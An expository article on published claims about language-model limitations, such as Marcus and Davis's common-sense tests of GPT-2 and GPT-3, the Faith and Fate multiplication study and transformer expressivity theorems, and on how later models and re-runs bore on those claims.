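# Published claims about what language models cannot do, and what later models did to them

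## What it means to say that a model cannot do something

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Since 2020, researchers and essayists have published many statements that such models cannot plan, multiply long numbers or solve some family of puzzles. A limitation claim is a published statement that a model, or a kind of model, cannot do some task. Later models have often done the tasks in question. Sometimes that refuted the claim. In other cases the original test had a fault, or the claim still holds in a narrower form, and it takes some work to tell these outcomes apart. Samuel Bowman, a researcher on language models, calls scholarly claims that make current systems seem less capable than they are "underclaiming". The best-known recent dispute, over a June 2025 paper on puzzles by researchers at Apple, was largely about whether the paper had found a limit of the models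 or a limit of the test.

### How a language model produces an answer

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In one run, called a forward pass, the network takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because of the randomness, the same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

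The network learns its probabilities from a very large body of text, in a phase called pretraining. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, complain that researchers use the term "large language model" without defining it. They propose defining it as a model that can generate text by selecting likely tokens from context, has been pretrained on at least about a billion tokens, and is then used for other tasks. This definition includes BERT, a 2018 model, and even tables of word-sequence frequencies compiled from enough text.

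A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much calculation it can do in one forward pass, however hard the question. Suppose a model is asked which weekday falls 100 days after a Tuesday. If it must reply with the weekday alone, it has a pass or two to work out "Thursday". If it first writes that 14 weeks make 98 days and that two days remain, it then only has to count two days on from Tuesday. These written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. They help because every token the model writes becomes input to all later passes, so the text serves as working memory and the total calculation grows with the length of the chain.

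Before late 2024, a model usually wrote a chain of thought because the user prompted it to, either by asking for step-by-step work or by putting worked solutions before the question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, meaning a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of text that led to good scores more likely. The resulting chains can run to many thousands of tokens and include checks, abandoned attempts and fresh starts. A test that demands an immediate answer therefore measures something different from one that allows pages of working, even when the questions are identical.

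Pretraining also makes models harder to test, because training text from the public internet may include the test questions or close copies of them. This is called contamination. Rogers and Luccioni cite a collaborative index that by 2024 listed 375 entries for various benchmarks and models. They also cite a study in which OpenAI's GPT models scored higher on older benchmarks than on newer ones, which they take as a strong sign of inflated scores, though the older tests might also just be easier. Contamination mostly raises scores, so it seldom explains a failure, but it can explain why a later model passes. A researcher who publishes a striking failure often includes the question and the right answer, and both may end up in the next model's training text.

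### The five parts of a claim

A limitation claim has five parts, though authors seldom write out all of them:

- the model: which system, in which version;
- the task: which questions, of what size and in what wording;
- elicitation: everything the testers do to get the model's best performance, including the prompt, examples, token budget, tools, repeated attempts and further training;
- scoring: how replies turn into marks, and what mark counts as success;
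- scope: how far the claim reaches beyond the things tested.

The harness is the software that sets a model's prompts, memory, tools and number of attempts in a test. It determines much of how the test draws out the model's abilities, but readers of a headline result rarely see it.

Whether a result overturns a claim depends on which systems and conditions the claim covers. The result overturns the claim if it shows one of those systems doing the task under those conditions.

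*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models, defines capability using symbols for four of the five parts. Let M be the model, Q a distribution of questions, P a distribution of prompts, and m(M; q, p) the score of M on question q with prompt p. The model has the capability if the average of m(M; q, p), over questions from Q and prompts from P, is significantly above a baseline τ and remains so under small changes of wording. The definition has no symbol for the fifth part, scope, which is introduced when someone later writes about the result.

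Under this definition, a test with a single prompt is one draw from P, so failing it is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Averaging over prompts also has a drawback, because a model that succeeds only with one unusually good prompt would count as lacking the capability. The paper deals with this by separating latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (intervening on the network's internal activity) can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training. "Cannot" in a limitation claim may mean either, and the difference matters to a reader who wants to know whether a better prompt could change the result.

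Elicitation can substantially change a model's score. Rogers and Luccioni cite an evaluation of 30 models, all of which were sensitive to the format of the prompt and to the choice and number of examples in it, and they note similar reports for models up to GPT-4. They also point out that GPT-3, with only a few examples in its prompt, averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while RoBERTa, an older and far smaller model, scored 84.6 after training on the tasks themselves. The GPT-3 score alone would therefore have understated what neural networks could already do on SuperGLUE.

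### From 25 failures to a general verdict

Suppose a researcher tests a model M on seating plans. Each question lists ten dinner guests and who refuses to sit beside whom, and M must seat them round a table. The researcher writes 25 questions and sends each to M once, with the same prompt P. A script marks all 25 replies wrong.

"M produced no valid plan in 25 trials" is already an inference about M's answers, based on the script's marks. The script may require commas between names and reject a numbered list, and some of the guest lists may have no solution. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faulty parsing of answers as reasons why a model may fail an item, and calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". It proposes grouping items with a similar structure and looking for failures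 that recur across the group. This guards against accidental failures but not against a faulty script, which will repeat the same error on all 25 replies.

"M practically never solves such lists with prompt P" is a claim about M's success rate, inferred from a sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of 25 failures in a row is (1 − p)^25, which is about 28% for a rate of 5% and about 7% for a rate of 10%. By the usual 95% standard, 25 failures rule out only rates above roughly 11%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as the probability of success under a limit on computation. It separates tasks where success is practically impossible from tasks that the model solves reliably, with a region of high variance in between. A 5% rate falls in that region. A host who asks once will probably not get a valid plan. But if the rate held for each list separately, 100 independent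 attempts per list and a program to check them would find a valid plan more than 99% of the time.

The claim "M cannot make seating plans" leaves out the prompt. It implies that M would fail however it was prompted, which the 25 trials hardly support. P may have asked for the plan at once, leaving no room for a chain of thought. M might succeed with two worked examples, or by writing and running a short search program. To support the claim, the researcher would have to look hard for conditions under which M succeeds, and report what they tried.

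"M cannot reason about constraints" is a claim about an ability rather than a task. Making seating plans is only one use of that ability, and M may be good at another, such as making exam timetables. Failing at the seating plan may not even show that M lacks the ability, since many people who can explain the problem and would solve it with pencil and paper would fail to solve it in their heads.

"Language models cannot reason about constraints" extends a result about one model, M, to all language models. M may have been small, two years old, or never trained to reason at length. Because the sentence gives no date, it also seems to cover models that nobody has trained yet. Trials on M alone cannot establish such a broad claim. Supporting it requires an argument about how language models work, such as a proof, or at least a record of failures that persist as models improve.

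Any of these steps can be justified. If a researcher has checked the script, tried a dozen prompts and tools, and seen the same failure in five models from different developers, the evidence supports much of the general claim. But readers can't tell from the claim's wording whether anyone did that work.

### A theorem about one kind of network

In 1969 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of a simple kind of neural network whose units add up weighted inputs and switch on if the sum reaches a threshold. A single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), which would require it to switch on exactly when the inputs differ. The unit switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ b, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is the threshold. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so b is greater than 0. It must switch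 on when either input alone is 1, so w₁ ≥ b and w₂ ≥ b. But then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2b, which is more than b, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1, where it should stay off.

Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons with a layer of detectors, each examining a limited number of points in an image, and one output unit that compared a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs with a threshold. They proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even (the parity task, of which XOR is the two-point case) only if at least one detector examines all the points. Parity does not depend on which points are lit, so one can average the machine over all rearrangements of the points, and its weighted sum becomes a polynomial in the number of lit points. The degree of that polynomial is at most the number of points the largest detector examines. To compute parity for n points,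 the sum must cross the threshold each time one more point lights up, and only a polynomial of degree at least n can cross it n times.

The proof that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR is about as good as a limitation claim can be. It specifies the model, the task and the scoring exactly, and elicitation doesn't matter because the proof covers every possible setting of the weights. But its scope is narrow, because a network can compute XOR with one added hidden unit. The hidden unit h switches on when both inputs are 1, and the output unit switches on when x₁ + x₂ − 2h reaches 1. *The Perceptron Controversy* includes its author's recollection of designing a two-layer solution within minutes of first hearing about the problem.

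Many readers took Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* as a verdict on neural networks in general. *Chapter 9*, a set of course notes from Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, explains that the proof showed only that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute XOR, but people believed that neural networks cannot. It calls this confusion "the most consequential misinterpretation in the history of AI". In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) blamed a research culture that wanted global judgments of mechanisms. He pointed out that more than half of the book was about things that perceptrons can do.

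The readers' verdict came partly from Minsky and Papert themselves, who had written of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", meaning the extension to many-layered networks. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, dates the phrase to 1969 and considers it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The fuller passage, which the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, is more careful. In it, the two call it an important research problem "to elucidate (or reject)" their judgment, and allow that someone may yet find a powerful theorem about learning in many-layered machines. The book's theorem still stands, but the judgment about many-layered networks, which the book labelled as a guess, proved wrong in the 1980s, when researchers learned to train networks with hidden layers. Papert describes one such network that learned XOR after 2,232 presentations of the inputs,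 and asks whether one should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

How much harm the misreading did is disputed. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later, and he argues that technical evidence alone never settles such a dispute. *The Perceptron Controversy* attributes the decline to technical limits on building larger networks at the time. Papert came to feel strongly how hard it is to establish the limits of any computing machine. He and Minsky had worked on perceptrons for years, and it sometimes took them years more to prove a single intuition or find the flaw in it.

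### Four ways a claim can fail

Claims about what language models cannot do fail in four ways, and some leave more of the claim true than others. The seating plans illustrate all four.

- The test was faulty. Some guest lists had no solution, or the script rejected valid plans. The claim then loses its evidence, but it may still be true, and only a repaired test can decide.
- The same model succeeds under other conditions. M fails with prompt P and succeeds when it has room for a chain of thought. "M fails with P" remains correct, while "M cannot make seating plans" is overturned, and was false on the day of publication.
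- A later model passes the same test. This leaves any claim about M itself untouched, since M fails as it always did. It overturns the claim about language models in general, provided that the later model did not meet the 25 lists and their answers in its training data.
- A later model passes the test but fails a close variant. It seats the ten guests of the original lists, but not twenty guests, or not ten guests with random strings for names. The claim survives in part, and needs a new description of the task that fits both results. Contamination is one possible explanation, and a real but narrow skill is another. The variant also needs the same scrutiny as the original test, because twenty guests may simply require a longer answer than the token budget allows.

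## Common-sense questions put to GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in the online magazine The Gradient. GPT-2 was OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It had not been trained to follow instructions, so a tester could only write the start of a passage and see how the model continued it. Marcus began one passage with "I have four plates and put one cookie on each", and GPT-2 gave the total number of cookies as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". When another passage added a trophy to two others, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole".

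Marcus granted that the model produced fluent text, stayed on topic and correctly gave Greek as the language of people from Athens. But when he tried five smaller places, it got only the Spanish city of Figueres right, and its answers to the same question varied widely from trial to trial.

From this, Marcus drew a conclusion about the old dispute between empiricists and nativists. Empiricists such as John Locke held that the mind starts almost blank and learns nearly everything from experience. Nativists, including Marcus, think that intelligence needs some built-in structure, such as a grammar or a notion of physical objects. GPT-2 started with almost none, so Marcus treated it as a test of Locke's view and wrote that "so far it has failed". He thought it was time to consider investing in different approaches. The words "so far" appropriately limit his claim, but a test of one model at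 one size can show only that the amount of training text and the size of the network were not enough.

GPT-3 followed within months, with 175 billion parameters. In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. The article included six failures. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, the narrator has left some clothes at the dry cleaner's and asks, "Where are my clothes?" GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes."

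Another prompt came from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis. Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top, because he already has one. The intended ending was "He will make you take it back", but GPT-3 wrote "He will get a top." Marcus and Davis wrote that the problem was still beyond AI language technology nearly fifty years later. They concluded that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more", and that more data would make such models more fluent but not trustworthy.

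They also reported an objection to their own case, which was that GPT-3 correctly chose "This is a safe mixture" when they recast the grape juice story as a multiple-choice question. They replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. That is a good argument about reliability, but it gives less support to the view that GPT-3 had no idea what grape juice is. However, one correct choice between two options is weak evidence either way.

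### What the full list contained

Marcus and Davis published all their trials as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They tried about 80 prompts, nearly all of them at two settings, for a total of 157 runs. At one setting GPT-3 always took the most probable continuation, and at the other it chose with some randomness. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

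The full list shows that at least two of the six failures printed in the article depended on the setting. In the article, GPT-3 got a wide table into the living room by sawing the door in half. At the other setting it took the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. A story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette ended, in the article, with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, but the other setting produced an acceptable ending.

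Marcus and Davis call their totals "essentially meaningless" because of how they chose the prompts. They wrote prompts to be hard, then tried them in AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game handled reasonably and kept no record of the dropped prompts. The list therefore shows that GPT-3 made errors of these kinds, but not how often.

### Re-runs on later models

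Changing the prompt was enough to get good answers to some of the older questions. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a poster on the forum LessWrong gave GPT-3 Marcus's GPT-2 examples, framed as questions to the physicist Stephen Hawking. The prompt described Hawking as answering clearly and correctly. The poster reported that GPT-3 handled all the examples well.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried fifteen of the published failures, word for word, on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*. Davis and Marcus responded by running their whole list on a 2022 version in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, another LessWrong poster gave it Alexander's fifteen prompts, in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*.

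| Model | Prompts | Passed | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | about 80, in 157 runs | 71 of 157 | Marcus and Davis |
| GPT-3, 2022 version | 9 that GPT-2 had failed | 5 to 7 | Alexander |
| GPT-3, 2022 version | 6 that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 | 4.5 | Alexander |
| GPT-3, 2022 version | 80 | 40 | Davis and Marcus |
| GPT-4, 2023 | the 15 that Alexander used | 15 | the LessWrong poster |

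The two 2022 re-runs seem to conflict, and much of the difference comes from how the testers chose their prompts. As Davis and Marcus pointed out, Alexander tested only prompts that an earlier model had failed, so he could find improvement but not the backsliding that also occurred. For example, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that a log with six frogs had seven after two left and three joined, but in 2022 it answered five.

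Re-testing failed prompts also produces apparent progress by luck. A model that gets each of six prompts right half the time will pass at least four in about 34% of attempts at the set, without having improved. The 2020 list suggests how large this effect can be. Every prompt on it had failed in AI Dungeon, and 71 of the 157 runs then passed on GPT-3, a closely related system.

On the full list, the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%, a difference well within chance for samples of this size. But Davis and Marcus marked the answers strictly. They failed a 2022 answer that told a diner without a spoon to ask the waiter for a spoon, a fork or a straw, because it included the fork. They also wrote that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers and mostly stuck to the subject, an improvement that barely shows in their tally.

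The scorers also disagreed about similar answers. In one prompt, a lawyer with a stained suit decides to wear a bathing suit to court. The 2022 model replied that this would normally be inappropriate and then suggested excuses. Alexander gave this answer half a mark. Davis and Marcus got a very similar reply, which added that a court might allow a bathing suit in hot weather, and marked it a failure.

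Some of the GPT-2 prompts were poor tests. After "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", both GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote "Spanish", where Marcus wanted "English". Alexander objected that Americans writing for other Americans do not say that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible continuation. When he asked for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English.

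GPT-4's score of fifteen out of fifteen is too high to be luck, though the poster did the scoring. The fifteen include Charniak's story about the top, which the 2022 model had failed both when Alexander tested it and when Davis and Marcus did. If the score is right, GPT-4 disproved the claim that this problem was beyond AI language technology. But MIT Technology Review had printed the story with its intended ending, so GPT-4 may have been trained on both.

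### Patched examples or a better ability

Marcus had raised that possibility a year earlier in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his June 2022 reply to Alexander. He accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right. He attributed this to larger collections of text, and added that OpenAI might have put specific published examples into the training data, which it kept secret. He considered the particular prompts much less important than whether the same kinds of error, in physical, social or causal reasoning, were still easy to find.

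Davis asked GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again, and told it to think step by step. It answered nine months from now, with the reasoning that a new cow must be born. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* collects more such answers, and Davis describes the collection as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He left out about ten correct answers to one of the stories.

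Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find many such failures within a day. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed. The bet in the title of his first post was a separate $100 bet with a reader over whether image generators would learn by June 2025 to follow complex descriptions, such as which coloured shape goes on top of which. In July 2025, Alexander announced in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that he had won.

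By 2022 Marcus and Alexander agreed that old errors would disappear and new ones would turn up, but they disagreed about what the new ones meant. Marcus thought they showed that language models had no internal model of the world, and that a larger network of the same kind would not acquire one. Alexander thought they might only show that the ability was still weak. He put the fifteen prompts to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child lacked a model of the world too. He tested only one child, but the result does show that a silly answer alone is not enough to tell a missing ability from an immature one.

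Marcus's proposed bet could not have settled this either, because both five failures and 250 could count as "lots of examples". Two people who try 500 prompts in a day will find about five failures in a model that is right 99% of the time, and about 250 in one that is right half the time.

A better test would give an old model and a new one both the published prompts and fresh prompts of similar difficulty. If developers had only repaired the known examples, the new model would do much better than the old one on the published prompts but hardly better on the fresh ones. If the ability had improved, the gains would be about equal. Someone outside the dispute should write the fresh prompts after both models have finished training, without first checking which ones either model fails. Each model should answer each prompt several times, and the scorers should not know which model they are marking.

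The people who re-ran the lists did a little to check whether the published examples had helped later models. Alexander checked each prompt against a similar one of his own and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. In the LessWrong discussion of GPT-4, one participant reworded a couple of the prompts and saw no drop in performance. Another doubted that published failures could have helped, since the web pages mostly showed GPT-3's wrong answers. But the critics also explained correct answers. In MIT Technology Review, for instance, they explained that one should tip the table on its side or take off its legs.

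Other researchers wrote new questions, though none of them ran the full comparison. Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022), in *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, compared several versions of GPT-3 with human norms on a tightly controlled common-sense test, which is much closer to a measurement than a list of glaring mistakes. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can’t Reason*, wrote 21 varied reasoning problems and analysed GPT-4's answers to each. He called the improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive but remained highly sceptical that GPT-4 could reason. His results support Marcus's prediction that an outsider could still find failures, but because he studied GPT-4's answers one by one, they give little evidence of how much the failure rate had changed.

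### Walking to the car wash

Users keep finding short questions that new models get wrong. The best-known is how many r's are in "strawberry", which is hard for a model that receives tokens instead of letters. A question that spread in early 2026 is closer to Marcus and Davis's prompts. The user wants to wash a car, mentions that the car wash is 50 metres away, and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. In *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot*, a writer for the car site MotorBiscuit describes trying a version with a distance of 40 metres. ChatGPT recommended walking and pointed out that cold starts are hard on an engine.

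Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, put the car wash question to 53 models for *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain why. According to his summary on the forum Hacker News, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, 42 wrongly chose to walk. He then asked each model ten more times, and only five of the eleven that had chosen to drive did so consistently. GPT-5 was right in seven of ten runs. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model scored zero. Wunderlich also asked 10,000 people, and reportedly only about 70% said to drive.

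As with GPT-3, the answers depended heavily on the conditions. Some users reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly with its reasoning mode switched on, and that GPT-5.2 did when they added that the car was at home. In a later Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.7 chose walking. Its explanation began as a justification of that choice, then mentioned the catch and concluded that one must drive. This suggests that it had to choose before writing out any reasoning.

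It is hard to say when newer models stopped failing, or whether they all have. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5, so progress was not steady. Opper's later polls are undated and cover different sets of models, some of them old. In one, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, chose to walk and 12 chose to drive. In another, 36 of 49 votes were for walking, and in a third, 15 of 29 were for driving. In a fourth, all six models, including GPT-5.4, answered correctly, but the choice was to walk or "take my car", which nearly gives the answer away. The original question and its solution are now widely available online, so a model that passes today may have learned the answer there. A new errand that needs the car, such as having its tyres changed, would be a better test.

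## Multiplication and the combining of steps

Multiplication avoids most of the marking disputes that Marcus and Davis's prompts caused. A product is either right or wrong, and a tester can generate unlimited new questions and add digits to make them harder. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) chose multiplication as one of three tasks that require combining many simple steps. They tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5) in the first months of 2023, and concluded that these models mostly match fragments of calculations from their training data.

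### Three tasks and a measure of difficulty

The multiplication questions had factors of up to five digits. Another task was a logic-grid puzzle, often called Einstein's puzzle. Several houses stand in a row, and clues such as "the cat owner lives next to the red house" determine who lives where and owns what.

The remaining task came from dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by first solving smaller versions of it. The model gets a list of whole numbers and must pick the ones with the largest sum, without picking two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the answer is 3 and 5. To find it, one works from the right and records the best total available from each position onwards. At each number, one either skips it and keeps the total from the next position, or takes it and adds the total from two positions on, whichever gives more. From right to left, the totals are 2, 5,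 5, 7 and 8.

Dziri and colleagues compared the difficulty of questions by drawing each calculation as a computation graph, in which every value is a node with arrows from the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the inputs are the digits 7, 4 and 9. The product 7 × 9 = 63 gives a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry, 7 × 4 = 28 plus the carried 6 makes 34, and joining 34 and 3 gives 343. The longest path to the answer has four arrows (from 9 to 63, 6, 34 and 343), so the reasoning depth is 4. Dividing the nine nodes by the depth gives an average parallelism of 2.25, a rough measure of how many values the solver must keep track of at once. The models' accuracy fell as average parallelism rose.

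### Accuracy before and after extra training

Without extra training, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Quanta Magazine's January 2025 article *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell to 4% with four-digit numbers. GPT-4 solved every logic puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each.

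To test whether the models had simply had too little practice, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers. The set included three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit questions, but no four-digit by three-digit ones. The fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on new questions of the sizes in the set. It answered only 2% of four-digit by three-digit questions correctly, according to Quanta Magazine. The other tasks showed the same pattern. For instance, the accuracy of a model trained on lists of up to five numbers dropped sharply on lists of six to ten.

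Because an immediate answer leaves no room for intermediate steps, the team also trained GPT-3 on questions with every step of the solution written out, a format they call a scratchpad. GPT-3 again did almost perfectly at the problem sizes it was trained on and failed on larger ones. GPT-4 did better at most sizes when its prompt included worked examples of this kind, but its accuracy still dropped to zero on large problems.

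The team ran two further experiments to check whether the training was at fault. The first tested for grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has learned its training examples. The team trained GPT-3 on multiplication for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no grokking. The second tested whether the way numbers are split into tokens was the problem, since a model may receive 1234 in uneven pieces, such as 123 and 4. The team trained GPT-2 XL from scratch with one token per digit, on 90 million examples of multiplying numbers of up to four digits. The model still failed to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers.

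The team did much more to make a model succeed than Marcus and Davis could, but its budget was limited. They estimated that training GPT-3 on every multiplication up to five digits by five would cost $12 million with answers alone and $700 million with the steps written out, and they invited groups with more resources to go further. They also tried several ways of writing out the steps and acknowledged that other ways might give different results.

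### Matching fragments

The conclusion about fragments rests mainly on a comparison of right and wrong answers. For each step in a model's working, Dziri and colleagues checked whether the training data contained the same step together with everything that led up to it. They found such matches significantly more often in the working for right answers than for wrong ones.

The written working also often failed to show how the model reached its answer. On four-digit by two-digit questions, which this version of the model had not been fine-tuned on, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had memorised many questions with their answers during pretraining. Models also learned shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits.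 Models often got these digits right when the whole product was wrong.

The comparison of right and wrong answers could also fit a model that had partly learned the method, since a student who has half learned long multiplication makes fewer mistakes with combinations she has practised. The drop in accuracy at untrained sizes is stronger evidence that fine-tuned GPT-3 had not learned the general method. But that evidence comes from one model trained in one way, while the paper's title refers to the "limits of transformers", the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer's layers update all the tokens of a text in parallel, and in each layer an operation called attention lets every token take in information from the others.

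### How small errors add up

Dziri and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect failure on long calculations. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, the chance that it gets all T steps right is p^T. For a 40-step calculation, that chance is about 45% when p = 0.98 and about 96% when p = 0.999.

If a model gets each step right independently with probability p, its chance of getting all T steps right tends to zero as T grows, for any p below 1. But small gains in p greatly increase the number of steps it can complete. A model succeeds half the time at about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, which is roughly 34 steps at p = 0.98 and 690 at p = 0.999.

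GPT-4's scores don't fit the formula with a fixed p. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products, or 9 for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit ones. If compounding alone explained GPT-4's 59% with three digits, it should have scored 0.59^(16/9), or about 39%, with four digits, but it scored 4%. Either its accuracy per step fell as the numbers grew, or it wasn't carrying out these steps, which is plausible if it answered without writing out its working.

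The formula also assumes that one mistake ruins the result. Dziri and colleagues relax this in a more general version. Let ε be the chance of a new mistake at each step, and c the chance, at each step after a mistake, of getting back to a correct value. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁),

and as n grows, sₙ approaches c/(c + ε) instead of zero. They assume that c is far smaller than ε, because a calculation that has gone wrong would return to the right value only by luck.

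It was reasonable to assume that errors would go uncorrected when models wrote each step once and moved on. The assumption fails for a model that can check its work, find the mistake and redo the step. If a model has a 2% chance of making an error at each step (ε = 0.02) and a 50% chance of recovering from an earlier one (c = 0.5), its success rate levels off at about 96% as the number of steps grows. Without recovery, a model would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time (p = 0.999) to do as well over 40 steps.

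Independence can also fail, which can make checking less useful. A model that gives 54 for 7 × 8 may well give 54 again when it checks, which would make c close to zero for this error. Checking the answer another way, such as dividing the product by one of the factors, is more likely to expose the error.

### What one forward pass can compute

Compounding is about how reliably a model carries out steps, while other results are about which calculations a transformer can represent even with ideal parameters.

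In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) compared a forward pass with a circuit of threshold gates. A threshold gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on, much like a unit in one of Minsky and Papert's perceptrons. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that every problem a transformer can solve in one forward pass is in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

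The limit comes from parallelism, which also makes transformers practical to train at a large scale. A transformer processes all tokens at once, so a longer text gives it more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems need more sequential steps than TC⁰ allows. If they are right, no transformer can solve every large system of linear equations in one forward pass.

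Merrill and Sabharwal limited their result to exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, and a transformer may easily solve the same problems when they are short. They also excluded models that read their own earlier output, as every model does when it writes a chain of thought.

Whether such a limit matters can depend on how long the input must be before it applies. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers cannot recognise parity, the task from Minsky and Papert's theorem. But Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou point out in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that his limit seems to apply only to unrealistically large inputs. Other researchers have since presented transformers that compute parity reliably for all practical purposes.

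The TC⁰ result also does not explain why GPT-4 was bad at multiplication. Dziri and colleagues note that all three of their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express, so the cause must be what GPT-4 had learned or how the testers prompted it.

### Combining two facts

Peng and colleagues wanted a limit closer to what people use language models for, so they studied function composition, which means applying one lookup to the result of another. A prompt might list the mothers of n people and the professions of n women, followed by the question "What is the profession of John's mother?"

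The proof models a single transformer layer as a conversation among three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows every woman's profession, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen, but Faye doesn't know which woman he will need, so she has to send him the whole list of women's professions. With n possible professions, that takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, two different lists will produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which one is right.

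In a transformer layer, the sentences about professions correspond to Faye, and they affect the answer only through a few sums. The layer has H attention heads working in parallel, and each head passes on d + 1 numbers of p bits each, where p now stands for precision. The total is H(d + 1)p bits. If that is less than n log₂ n, the layer must get some answers wrong.

For example, a layer with 96 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers can pass on 198,144 bits, so the theorem applies once each list has more than about 14,350 entries. Beyond that length, Peng and colleagues put the error rate at R/(3n log₂ n) or more, where R is the number of missing bits. With 20,000 entries per list, this guarantees errors on at least about 10% of questions. The guaranteed error rate is always below one third, because R is always smaller than n log₂ n.

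The theorem covers one layer, and modern language models have dozens. A second layer could take the name Helen from the first and look up her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the result breaks down for multiple layers. Yet in their introduction they treat the theorem as proof that language models cannot compose functions reliably, and state that "function composition is an inherent weakness of the Transformer architecture".

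Peng and colleagues used an argument about memory for networks with many layers. A transformer with a fixed number of layers needs only about the logarithm of the prompt length in working memory for one forward pass. Under a widely accepted but unproven conjecture, this is too little for some general problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit or deciding whether any chain of permitted steps leads from a given start to a given goal. Peng and colleagues believe that this "goes a long way towards explaining" the failures in *Faith and Fate*, because multiplication is an example of evaluating a circuit. But multiplication is a special case, and a special case can be much easier than the general problem. Multiplying numbers of a given length always uses the same circuit, while the general problem requires a method that works for any circuit in the prompt.

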